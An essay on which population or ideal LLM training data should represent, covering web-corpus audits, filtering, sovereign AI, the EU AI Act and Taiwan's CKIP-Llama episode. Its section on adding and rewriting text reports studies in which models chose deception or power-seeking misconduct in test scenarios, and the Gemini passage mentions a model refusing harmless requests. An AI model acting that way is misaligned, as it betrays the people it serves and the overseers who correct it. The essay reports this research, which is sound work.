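The web is becoming a worse record of human writing. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and 2026, ran software that detects AI writing, and corrected for its errors. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Since early 2025 the share has grown by about eight percentage points a year. The share of pages with AI text was 11.6% on the sites most central to the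 web's link network and 27.5% on the least connected ones, most of which are run by small businesses, local clubs and individuals. A developer who crawls more of these sites to reach ordinary people's writing will therefore also collect a larger share of pages with AI text.

Opinions are harder to mirror, because a view counts every time someone posts it. Critics have inferred opposite slants. Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than among the public, reasoning from who posts online, who leaves after harassment, and what crawlers and filters miss. In *Gramsci's Nightmare* (2025), the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman cites studies that find a leftward lean in models' answers, which people often attribute to the politics of the journalists and academics who wrote much of the text. Both could be right about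 different parts of the web. Finding out would require comparing the views in a corpus with those in an opinion survey, and neither argument includes such a comparison.

A faithful sample of text can also be a bad guide to facts, because a true statement can be rare in it. Suppose 1,000 pages mention the idea that people use only 10% of their brains, and 700 repeat it while 300 correct it. If a model in pretraining gives the myth probability p, its average score for predicting these pages is

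0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is highest when p = 0.7. The model that best fits the corpus therefore prefers the myth by more than two to one. A large model can do better in practice, because myths and corrections tend to appear on different kinds of page, and post-training can teach it to answer in the style of the careful ones. But then the developer has decided which pages are careful. Some facts are also rare in text because everyone knows them and nobody bothers to write them down.

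Madame Pratolungo's example was GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that associated Muslims with violence, although the great majority of the world's roughly two billion Muslims are not violent. The association may well have matched the model's training text. An output can match its training text and still be false, which complicates the US dispute over laws that would make developers alter "truthful outputs".

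Reliable text may also be getting scarcer in web corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets against the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for accuracy. They found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. High-rated outlets supplied 0.46% of the tokens in the 2020 release of FineWeb, a filtered English version of Common Crawl, and 0.26% in the 2025 release. Blocking probably explains part of the fall, but the figures don't prove it, because the blocking rates are for OpenAI's crawler and FineWeb depends on Common Crawl's. Some newspapers, including the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, have let OpenAI in while blocking its competitors, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti link such exceptions to licensing deals. A developer with enough money can therefore license some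 of the text that is missing from open web corpora.

### Who writes the web

Zuckerman describes the writers of the open web as Wikipedia editors, the bloggers of the 2000s, Reddit users, and thousands of uncredited reporters, authors and academics. He uneasily counts himself among them. His blog supplied about 400,000 tokens to C4, a dataset Google researchers built from a 2019 web crawl, and ranks 42,458th among its sources. If C4's 156 billion tokens were divided equally among the world's roughly 1.5 billion English speakers, each would have about 100, so Zuckerman has nearly 4,000 times an equal share.

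The surveys that Bender and colleagues cite show who some of the other writers are. In 2016, 67% of Reddit's US users were men, and 64% were between 18 and 29. Women and girls made up between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's editors. Reddit's users also influenced which text from other sites was used for training, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages they had linked to, then filtered the web text for GPT-3 by its resemblance to those pages.

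### What the C4 audit found

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) provided some of the first documentation of a web-scale corpus, C4. The largest single source in C4 was Google's patent site, which includes patents translated into English by software, so the corpus already contained machine-generated text. In a sample of its pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the US, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide to a site's origin, since a Nigerian site may use an American data centre, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

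Dodge and colleagues also rebuilt the corpus without its block list of roughly 400 words. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. Long pages have more chances to contain a forbidden word. Only 31% of the removed documents fell into largely sexual groups, and others concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

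The list used to filter C4 removed some varieties of English far more often than others. Dodge and colleagues sorted documents with a model that estimates which variety a text resembles. The list had removed 42% of the documents closest to African American English and 32% of those closest to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so it may misjudge web pages, but the gap is wide. After filtering, White-aligned English made up 97.8% of C4 and African American English 0.07%. The list was also especially likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation.

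C4 therefore poorly represents the world as it is, even the world as it appears on the web. Goldberg's argument counts against the block list as much as the audit does, because C4 would give a model few slurs and also little of the ordinary writing in which gay people describe their lives. Dodge and colleagues, who worry mainly about harm to minorities, also recommend against using block lists on web text, so the two sides of the 2021 dispute agree on this point.

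### Newer audits

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested the same word list alongside more recent filters. They ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of real people each one removed. The C4 list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. The other word list and the toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, usually a larger share for women than for men.

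Quality filters removed far more. One that favoured pages resembling those linked from Reddit removed between 33% and 45% of the mentions, depending on the group. It removed mentions of men more often, so women's share rose from about 21% to 25%. The filter was also a poor safeguard, since it kept about 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The counts of mentions cover only people with entries in Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, where men and Westerners already predominate.

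Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. The C4 list had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which their systems disagreed. Two students also can't represent the range of views on what is harmful.

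The newest evidence on quality filters is more reassuring. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended two English quality filters to other languages. They had a language model translate about five million documents from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with the English filters, and trained a small classifier to predict those scores from the original text. They kept the top 10% of documents in each language and trained models of up to eight billion parameters on them. These models did about as well as those trained with existing multilingual filters, and no worse on tests of regional and cultural knowledge.

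This is good evidence that a filter with English standards need not remove knowledge about other places, at least the kind that multiple-choice tests measure. The tests weren't designed to measure whether the remaining documents contain the same opinions, dialects or kinds of writer as the 90% that were removed. Quality filters may also favour certain subjects. *Gaperon* (2025), a project to build English–French models, found that the educational subset of FineWeb is partly biased towards subjects that help on benchmarks.

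These audits concern filters that outsiders can run. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that disclosure had declined. The reports on GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several others don't mention any filter for harmful text. Nobody outside the companies can say how closely the leading models' training data resembles the web.

### A model of Reddit and a general assistant

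Goldberg's argument fits almost perfectly when a sociologist wants a model for studying how people talk on Reddit. The slurs and prejudices are part of what the sociologist is studying, so toxicity filters or post-training for politeness would spoil the model.

Even so, the sociologist has to make several decisions. Rogers calls GPT-2's corpus a representative sample of the worldview of Reddit users, but it consists of articles they linked to, which show what they read and recommended rather than how they write. The posts themselves would be better. Deduplication would delete the catchphrases that users repeat, which are part of how they talk. Moderators have already removed some posts, and if every remaining post counts equally, the heaviest posters will dominate. Rogers notes that studying the world as it is takes much more work on data than the field currently does, because researchers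 have to show that the corpus represents what they want to study.

Only part of the argument applies to a general assistant, whose users mostly wrote none of its corpus. The assistant does need to recognise slurs and understand people who write in dialects that filters tend to remove, which is a reason to keep more of the web's offensive and non-standard text than many developers do. The Dutch project described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) instead leaves out Reddit and Common Crawl, partly to avoid offensive and outdated opinions.

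Goldberg's suggestion of handling unwanted output in the application also suits an assistant. Developers already do this with guardrails, separate models that check users' requests and the assistant's answers. But guardrails seem to have the same fault as the word lists. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested three of them on sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Alibaba's guardrail flagged 68.3% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 43.6% of those mentioning people who are not transgender, and the other two showed similar gaps. The sentences came from web pages, not real conversations, so the rates in use may differ. Still, application developers have to decide what counts as harmful, just as the makers of a corpus do.

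The premise that a model should reflect actual use is least helpful for an assistant. Users usually want to know what is true, and the number of times people repeat a claim is weak evidence for that. They also ask about places that the web covers thinly. A Kashmiri colleague of Zuckerman's uses ChatGPT for writing prompts, and it does well with a story about a young man in London or Paris. When he asks for one set in Srinagar, the largest city in Kashmir, he gets generic details of a developing country that would convince an American but not a Kashmiri. A corpus that matched the web's proportions exactly would not fix this, because the web has much more about London than about Srinagar.

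## The second target: the world as it ought to be

Even if a developer built a corpus that matched the world exactly, with Srinagar covered as thoroughly as London, it would still record a world in which some people have treated others unjustly. Injustice that accurate data records is called historical bias. Better sampling can't remove it, because the injustice is in the world itself.

Accurate data can record the results of injustice. A system that makes decisions from such data helps perpetuate the injustice, because its decisions shape the world that later data will describe. It may therefore be right for training data to represent an ideal instead of the world as it is.

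### The life insurance dispute

Chasalow and Levy retell a dispute that tests each step. In the 1880s thousands of African Americans applied to the major American life insurance companies. Most companies would sell to them, but charged them the same premiums as white customers for only two thirds of the benefit, so each dollar of cover cost a Black customer 50% more. The companies said their reason was statistical, not racial, and cited the 1870 census and other data that showed higher death rates among African Americans. Slavery had ended only five years before that census and discrimination continued, so the figures may well have been right. But the insurers also claimed that the difference would be permanent. The historian Dan Bouk, whose account Chasalow and Levy follow, calls this "fatalizing", because it used past data to assign people a fate.

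From 1884, activists won anti-discrimination laws in several Northern states. They argued that the Civil War had broken the link between slavery and what came after, so past death rates could not represent the new era. They also made a separate claim that equality was a right, so insurers owed Black customers equal benefits even if Black death rates were higher and stayed higher.

The first claim is factual, and better data could settle it. A developer who drops old text because it no longer describes the present is still aiming at the world as it is. Only the second claim supports aiming at the world as it ought to be.

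The insurers' policy also shows how acting on accurate data can prolong an injustice. Smaller payouts left Black families with less money after a death, which probably did nothing to lower the next generation's death rate.

The conclusion is harder to reach. The activists asked companies to stop setting benefits by the census, not to alter it, and an insurer can keep an accurate mortality table and still charge equal prices. A language model can't do this so easily, because it learns what the world is like and how to talk about people from the same text. Suppose 80% of a country's surgeons are men and the corpus reflects this exactly. If a user asks what share of surgeons are men, the model should answer 80%. If the user asks for a story about a surgeon, a model that always picks the most likely word will write about a man every time. A developer may want the actual share to determine the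 first answer but not the second. Experiments are needed to tell whether that requires changing the corpus.

### Fixing the values of one moment

Bender and colleagues also warn of "value-lock", in which technology that relies on a language model keeps older and less inclusive views in use after people have begun to abandon them. Social movements change how people talk, partly on purpose. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and sooner after they happened, and created and updated articles about earlier ones. A model trained on an older copy of the encyclopedia would have learned from the less complete coverage.

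In 2021, Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with social change. Companies now replace their models much more often, which eases the problem, though each new corpus still contains decades of old text. Retraining also doesn't help movements that the press ignores. Bender and colleagues note that news outlets tend to ignore peaceful protests and cover violent ones, usually critically.

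An idealised corpus can lock values in too, because it preserves what its makers believed when they edited it. Someone editing a corpus in 1950 to match enlightened opinion would have kept many views that most people now reject, and might have cut some dissenters who turned out to be right.

### Removing text

A developer can pursue an ideal by removing text, by adding or rewriting text, or by leaving the corpus alone and steering the model in post-training. Removal is the most common approach, and it works well against specialised knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Deleting single tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects than deleting whole documents. Filtering worked better for larger models. In medicine, the largest filtered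 model performed like an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power.

Removing text from the training data does much less against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats gave models protection that lasted even when people tampered with them afterwards. Filtering out toxic text gave no such protection against toxicity or against a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. A plausible reason is that a model can learn a laboratory method only from text that describes it, but can put together an insult from ordinary words. Filtering probably does little against prejudice too, since much of it consists of associations spread thinly over inoffensive pages.

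### Adding and rewriting text

Bender and colleagues would seek out text from communities that the web under-represents, and they cite how movements to decolonise education use oral histories. Adding real writing or speech from people left out, unlike adding invented text, makes the record more complete, so someone who wants a corpus to show the world as it is could agree to it.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes a simple way to create gender-balanced training data, tested on small models that learn from about as much language as a child hears. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender switched, which made the corpus about 59% larger. Gender bias normally grew steadily during training, and the balanced corpus stopped most of that growth. The model learned some features of language more slowly but had nearly caught up by the end. A control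 corpus with the same number of random repeated sentences caused the same delay but reduced bias only a little, so most of the reduction came from the balancing. However, many of the copies are untrue. A model trained on a corpus that mentions female surgeons as often as male ones may write better stories but give the wrong answer when asked how many surgeons are women.

The larger experiments have mostly concerned a different ideal, good conduct by AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power makes it more likely to act that way. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens each, then gave them scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was a kind of misconduct that safety researchers worry about.

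| Training text | Misconduct chosen, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misconduct chosen, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% synthetic text added, with AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% synthetic text added, with AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples did far more than removing bad ones. The first row is less alarming than it looks, because a model guessing at random would choose misconduct half the time. Part of the difference between the models remained after identical post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose misconduct 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model given extra stories of bad AI also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training.

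Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, kept harmful documents in the training data and added comments to them. Another language model wrote a short first-person reflection in about 10% of the training documents, including every document that a classifier had scored as harmful. In each reflection, it judged the preceding passage against a constitution, a written list of principles for the assistant. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. The model being trained still learned what people write, but also how the assistant should judge it.

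Minder and colleagues compared three-billion-parameter models with identical post-training. On moral dilemmas that their training had not targeted, the model with reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the model without them. Filtering out the harmful documents produced no such gain. In a smaller experiment, a model that learned from the reflections but not from the harmful documents followed the constitution hardly better than a model with no reflections, so the harmful documents seem to have contributed to the reflections' effect.

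The two teams disagree about timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last 10% of base training. Minder and colleagues found that reflections added late in training made a model harder to trick into harmful answers but did not improve its choices in the dilemmas. This may be because Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents showed AI systems in situations much like those in the test, while the reflections were comments on ordinary web pages.

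The strongest evidence against relying on added text comes from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which a model chooses ships for trading runs, and trained models on up to a billion tokens of documents about how dispatchers behave there. In one version dispatchers follow a charter of rules, and in the other they maximise profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a large model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit. The model followed the charter 13% of the time, although it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

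Training on the charter documents also generalized weakly to rules that the later examples never demonstrated. A model fine-tuned only on the other rules followed these 53% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents and 19% if it had not. A second model improved only from 26% to 37%. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than theirs. Still, a real post-training set comes from many sources, and some of it very likely contradicts the ideal the developer wrote into the corpus.

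### Leaving the corpus alone

Goldberg suggested letting the model learn from language as people use it and dealing with unwanted output later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on a fixed amount of C4, the filtered web corpus, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic and used software to score the output's toxicity from 0 to 100.

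| Treatment | Toxicity with no 4chan text | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained without it before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. One treatment, steering, finds the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the other way as the model writes. Li and colleagues think a model trained on little toxic text stores the concept of toxicity tangled up with unrelated ones, so suppressing it damages other abilities, and that more examples make the concept more distinct and easier to suppress. For steering, the benefit peaked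 at around 10% 4chan data and shrank beyond that.

Strong steering made the 4chan-trained model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the bottom row makes that model look better than it is. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of that model, which scored 8.2, and strong steering of the other, which scored 19.8, because the two reduced quality by about the same amount. The gap is still large. The scoring software is a more serious weakness. Bender and colleagues noted that it tends to rate sentences as more toxic when they merely mention marginalised groups, and many of the test prompts were about such groups.

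Keeping the bad text isn't always necessary for control. Rathi and Radford could still train their filtered models to behave as intended on medical questions, the subject they had removed. But together, these experiments give little support to the idea that an ideal model needs a corpus without the world's faults. Adding a small amount of text that expresses the ideal worked better than removing text that violates it, and in two of the experiments the violating text helped. Early additions seem to instil values more deeply, but later training can override them, so a developer who idealised the corpus would still need post-training. The models, except those of Baines and colleagues, were small by current standards, and most of the tests concerned insults or the conduct of AI systems. None of the studies measured anything like the insurers' problem, in which an accurate generalisation about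 a group leads to unequal treatment of its members.

### An ideal taken from a tradition

The ideals in these experiments came from the researchers or from common views about AI safety. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) draws its ideals from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven scholars in three teams spent about a year asking several language models questions and looking for answers that fell short of this framework. When at least one answer was unacceptable, they wrote a better one, edited a model's answer or drew on outside sources. This produced 2,782 question-and-answer examples and 5,386 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, in Arabic and English. Theology accounted for 42% of the questions, and the rest included politics, medicine, gender and finance.

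The framework doesn't rule on every question. It calls for accurate facts and for a distinction between consensus, majority and minority positions among scholars. It also allows a model to leave a matter to personal choice or to question the assumptions behind a prompt, such as what counts as harm or autonomy. The scholars faulted models for claiming certainty on disputed points, but also for staying neutral when the tradition does give an answer. They also marked answers down for bringing up Islam unprompted.

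Sencar and colleagues did not change the pretraining corpus. They added the 2,782 examples to a post-training set of about 2.9 million, roughly 0.1% of the total. In blind comparisons on 150 new questions, assessors preferred the resulting model in 51.3% of judgments and the unmodified one in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs did not clearly improve the results further. Scores on general Arabic and English benchmarks hardly changed.

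This is decent evidence that a small, carefully written set can move a model towards a specified ideal without changing the corpus. It is weaker evidence that the model now reflects the tradition well. The three assessors were the team leaders who had developed the framework, and they agreed little on individual questions, scoring 0.142 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The new answers were also more than twice as long on average, and the assessors tended to prefer longer answers. Sencar and colleagues say that seven other experts might have judged some questions differently, and that the data don't represent what Muslims in general believe. A survey of Muslims could test whether a corpus matches Muslim opinion, but it couldn't show whether the scholars had reasoned well from their sources.

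### When the ideal overrides the facts

In February 2024 users of Google's Gemini asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, and some of the soldiers it drew in Nazi-era uniforms were Black or Asian. It also drew non-white versions of America's founders. Within days Google suspended the feature's ability to generate pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, explained on the company's blog that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want a range. He said the tuning hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

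Critics of the second target often cite this case, and it does count against applying an ideal regardless of the question. Gemini treated a request about the past like a request for a story about a surgeon. But the argument for equal treatment gives no reason to misrepresent the past, and an ideal meant to address historical injustice depends on an accurate record of it. The activists of the 1880s needed an accurate account of slavery to explain why the death rates were high, and a picture of a racially mixed German army hides the racism of the regime it fought for.

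The case is also a warning that leaving the corpus alone may not protect the facts. Google blamed its tuning, not its training pictures. Even if the data contains the facts about 1943, an instruction applied afterwards can override them.

### Whose ideal?

Gemini's mistake was easy to see because photographs of the German army exist, but there is no such record of how often a picture of "a doctor" should show a woman. One person might want half, another the actual share in the user's country, and a third whatever the user finds least surprising. Such choices also depend on place. Rogers gives the example of skin tone, which is a basis for discrimination in both India and the United States but is a proxy for race in the US and for ethnicity, caste and class in India. A corpus edited to remove one kind of prejudice may still contain the other.

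Someone has to choose the target, whether a corpus is meant to match a record or an ideal. People who disagree about a record can compare the corpus with a census, a survey or an archive, which may show that one of them is wrong, but people who disagree about an ideal have no such test. The methods for instilling an ideal can't be used to decide between ideals, because they work for different ones. In the trading-ship experiments, documents about profit worked about as well as documents about the charter (92% against 90%). The same techniques could serve the principles in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, concern for animals, as in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), or Elon Musk's plan to have his company's model rewrite the corpus of human knowledge.

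Rogers accepts the objection but thinks it counts against imposing one set of values on everyone, not against curation. She proposes that developers document their models, so that users know whose world a model represents, and that they announce their policies and revise them as users' preferences change. Projects such as Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped to write a model's principles, are a step towards that. Documentation lets people object to an ideal, or choose another model if there is one, but it doesn't give the developer authority to choose for them.

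An ideal can still be partly checked. People can point out that it contradicts itself or rests on a false belief, such as the insurers' belief in permanent differences. A tradition also has its own texts and methods to check against. Sencar and colleagues, for example, used software to find quotations from the Qur'an in their data and replace them with verified versions. Such checks can show that someone has applied an ideal badly, but not that the ideal should govern a model that people outside the tradition also use. The activists of the 1880s had a similar difficulty, since no mortality table could prove that insurers owed their customers equal benefits. They took the claim to state legislatures, which had the authority to settle it, but only within their own borders.

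## The third target: the people of one jurisdiction

One way to decide whose ideal should shape a corpus is to let states choose, since they already have ways of settling disagreements about how their people should live. The target population is then the people under one government. According to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, delegates from more than 100 countries met in Bangkok in February 2026 and adopted a declaration on "AI sovereignty", which states that countries must own the development of models if the models are to reflect their "languages, cultures, and values".

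Advocates of sovereign AI tend to conflate four arguments: self-government, fit with local law, service to neglected speakers, and independence from foreign suppliers. Only one of them clearly requires a different pretraining corpus.

### What each argument supports

The argument from self-government starts from models' influence on public debate. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, point out that a model frames issues for citizens and presents some conclusions as reasonable. A government that relies on a foreign company's model may give up control over how the model treats the country's history or identity. During the 2024 US election, OpenAI set its own rules for political content without any electorate's approval.

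This is a good reason for a public to want control over contested answers, but it can get much of that control after pretraining. Sencar and colleagues moved a model towards one religious tradition's standards with fewer than 3,000 sample answers. The argument supports changing the corpus only to the extent that post-training can't provide that control.

Fit with local law is a more practical concern. A model that has read mostly American text may answer as if American law applied, so a tenant in Nairobi who asks about a deposit could get an answer that applies in California. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software finds the relevant local documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Retrieval also makes it easier to keep up with changes in the law, since an official can replace a repealed statute in a database the same day but can't easily remove it from a trained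 model. Building a legal AI system locally doesn't guarantee good answers. New York City spent more than $600,000 on its own legal chatbot and shut it down because its advice was unreliable. Lu and colleagues think a reliable commercial model with retrieval may be safer in such cases.

Retrieval is of little use to people whose language the model can barely read, so the training corpus itself has to change. Companies have little commercial reason to serve Lao or Khmer speakers, but a government can decide to serve them anyway. When the team behind SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages, began its second version, good open models were available. Many of them had been trained on too little Khmer, Burmese and Lao, so the team continued pretraining such models on regional text.

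The argument from independence is that a foreign provider can raise its prices, alter its model or withdraw it during a crisis. A government can protect itself by keeping a copy of a model on machines it controls, which also keeps citizens' records under local law. The training data hardly matters for this purpose, because a model trained entirely on American text and running in Hanoi is as hard for a foreign company to switch off as one trained on Vietnamese. Local hosting doesn't bring complete independence, though. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) describes a Stanford report which found that "sovereign" products from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI give countries more control over location and jurisdiction, but not over the underlying technology.

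| Argument | What it calls for | Does the pretraining corpus have to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | Public control over how a model handles contested questions | Only where post-training falls short |
| Fit with local law | Up-to-date local documents for each answer | Rarely |
| Service to neglected speakers | Much more text in their languages | Yes |
| Independence from suppliers | A model the state can run and replace | No |

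Governments can also restrain a foreign model without owning one themselves. After Elon Musk's xAI released a feature that let users make non-consensual sexualised images of women and children, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned its model, Grok, until the company added restrictions.

The reasons teams give for building a model from scratch often have little to do with whom the corpus represents. The team behind Apertus, Switzerland's open model, told Lu and colleagues that a new public supercomputer had prompted the project, and that they wanted to show developers could respect data owners' rights. The Singapore team's first aim was to learn how to train models. It also needed a model that businesses could use, which the licence of Meta's first Llama model didn't allow.

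### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written a form of the jurisdictional target into law for high-risk systems. Under the current wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data for training, validating and testing these systems must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for their intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties, including for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The data must also take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the purpose requires.

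The European Commission's *Article 42* presumes that a provider has met the second of these duties, fitting the system to its setting, if the provider trained and tested the system on data reflecting that setting. The presumption doesn't cover the duty to use representative data.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. One covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, when EU product law listed in Annex I of the Act requires an outside body to check the product. Medical devices are an example. Article 10 does not apply directly to products in Section B of that annex, which include aircraft and, since a 2026 amendment, machinery.

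The other route covers the uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. They fall into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as benefits, credit and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and asylum
- courts and elections

A system for one of these uses is exempt from the rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

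No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. It will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it in the amending law because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A type of system already lawfully on the market when the rules start to apply can generally stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly.

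A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk just because millions of people use it. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of general-purpose models must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. None of these duties concerns representativeness. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to describe the languages in the data, especially the EU's official ones. They have to mention national, regional or demographic features only where the information is readily available and relevant. They report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and don't have to disclose the exact mix. A developer could therefore comply even if its training data contained almost no Maltese.

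Even for high-risk systems, Article 10 protects the people the system is used on, wherever they come from, rather than a state's citizens. If a German agency buys software to assess asylum claims, the relevant population is asylum seekers, many of whom speak Pashto or Tigrinya and have never voted in Germany. A company has to consider conditions where its system is used, regardless of where the company is based, so an American company that sells hiring software in Portugal has to consider Portuguese conditions.

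### CKIP-Llama and Taiwan's response

In October 2023 a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, put a trial chatbot online called CKIP-Llama-2-7b, a version of Meta's Llama 2 adapted to handle the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. When asked the date of National Day, it gave China's, 1 October, instead of Taiwan's, 10 October. *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reports that users also found it gave China's national anthem as their own and answered questions about the constitution with China's. According to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023), it named Xi Jinping as Taiwan's leader. The academy took it down on 9 October, within days of its release.

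Accounts of the cause differ. Lee Yuh-jye, a researcher at the academy, told the Taipei Times (2023) that the source was web content from China, which the chatbot was exposed to through Llama 2. That would put the fault in the pretraining corpus. The academy's president, James Liao, said the researcher had taken data in the simplified characters used in China and converted it to traditional ones. The data included COIG, a Chinese collection of sample questions and answers for post-training.

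One of the chatbot's other answers supports Liao's account. When asked who had made it, the chatbot named Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and it said its nationality was Chinese. A model is unlikely to learn that about itself from ordinary web pages, but it could easily learn it from sample conversations written for a different chatbot. Pretraining may also have contributed. Still, the episode is a better reason to check post-training data than to build a national pretraining corpus, although Lee took it as a reason to build one.

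The case also exposes a gap in any target defined by language. Converting the characters changes the script but leaves a date such as 1 October unchanged. A developer who checked only that the text was Chinese and in the characters Taiwanese people read would have found nothing wrong. The researcher had not set out to represent Taiwan's population. Academia Sinica said the project was meant to improve Llama 2's handling of traditional Chinese, and the project had produced analyses of people and events in the Ming and Qing dynasties. It was not designed to answer questions about the anthem.

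Politicians on both sides treated the answers as a security problem. Fan Yun, of the governing Democratic Progressive Party, called them a matter of "cognitive warfare". Sean Liao, of the more Beijing-friendly Kuomintang, thought such data was more dangerous than TikTok, according to Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024).

Taiwan already had a national project, TAIDE, which the government had started in April 2023, six months before the incident. Its developers also adapted Llama models, but added only text from Taiwanese sources, such as government documents, newspapers and research papers. By its third year the project was short of text, according to Li in *Government Use of Copyrighted Works*, and its supporters were asking for permission to train on copyrighted material. The Control Yuan, a state body that investigates the rest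 of the government, found that TAIDE had only 58 datasets from the public sector. Only 2% of government websites carried a notice that let developers copy them freely. The Control Yuan faulted both the cabinet and the digital ministry.

About a year after the investigators questioned officials, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs opened a national collection of training text, announced in its *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online*. By May 2026 the collection held over 1.2 billion tokens from more than 200 agencies, according to the ministry's *臺灣主權 AI 訓練語料庫地方政府語料上架工作坊* (2026), an invitation to a workshop for local officials. Apertus trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 12,000 times as many. Taiwan's collection is large enough for post-training a model that someone else has trained, but far too small to replace that model's pretraining corpus.

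Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs wants text that people have written and reviewed, such as government publications and research reports, according to its slides for local governments, *建構「臺灣主權 AI 訓練語料庫」地方政府語料徵集研商會議* (2026). This keeps out errors and machine-written pages, and it probably helps a model answer questions about the constitution. But officials and scholars wrote most of this text, so it represents Taiwan's institutions much better than it does the way Taiwanese people talk.

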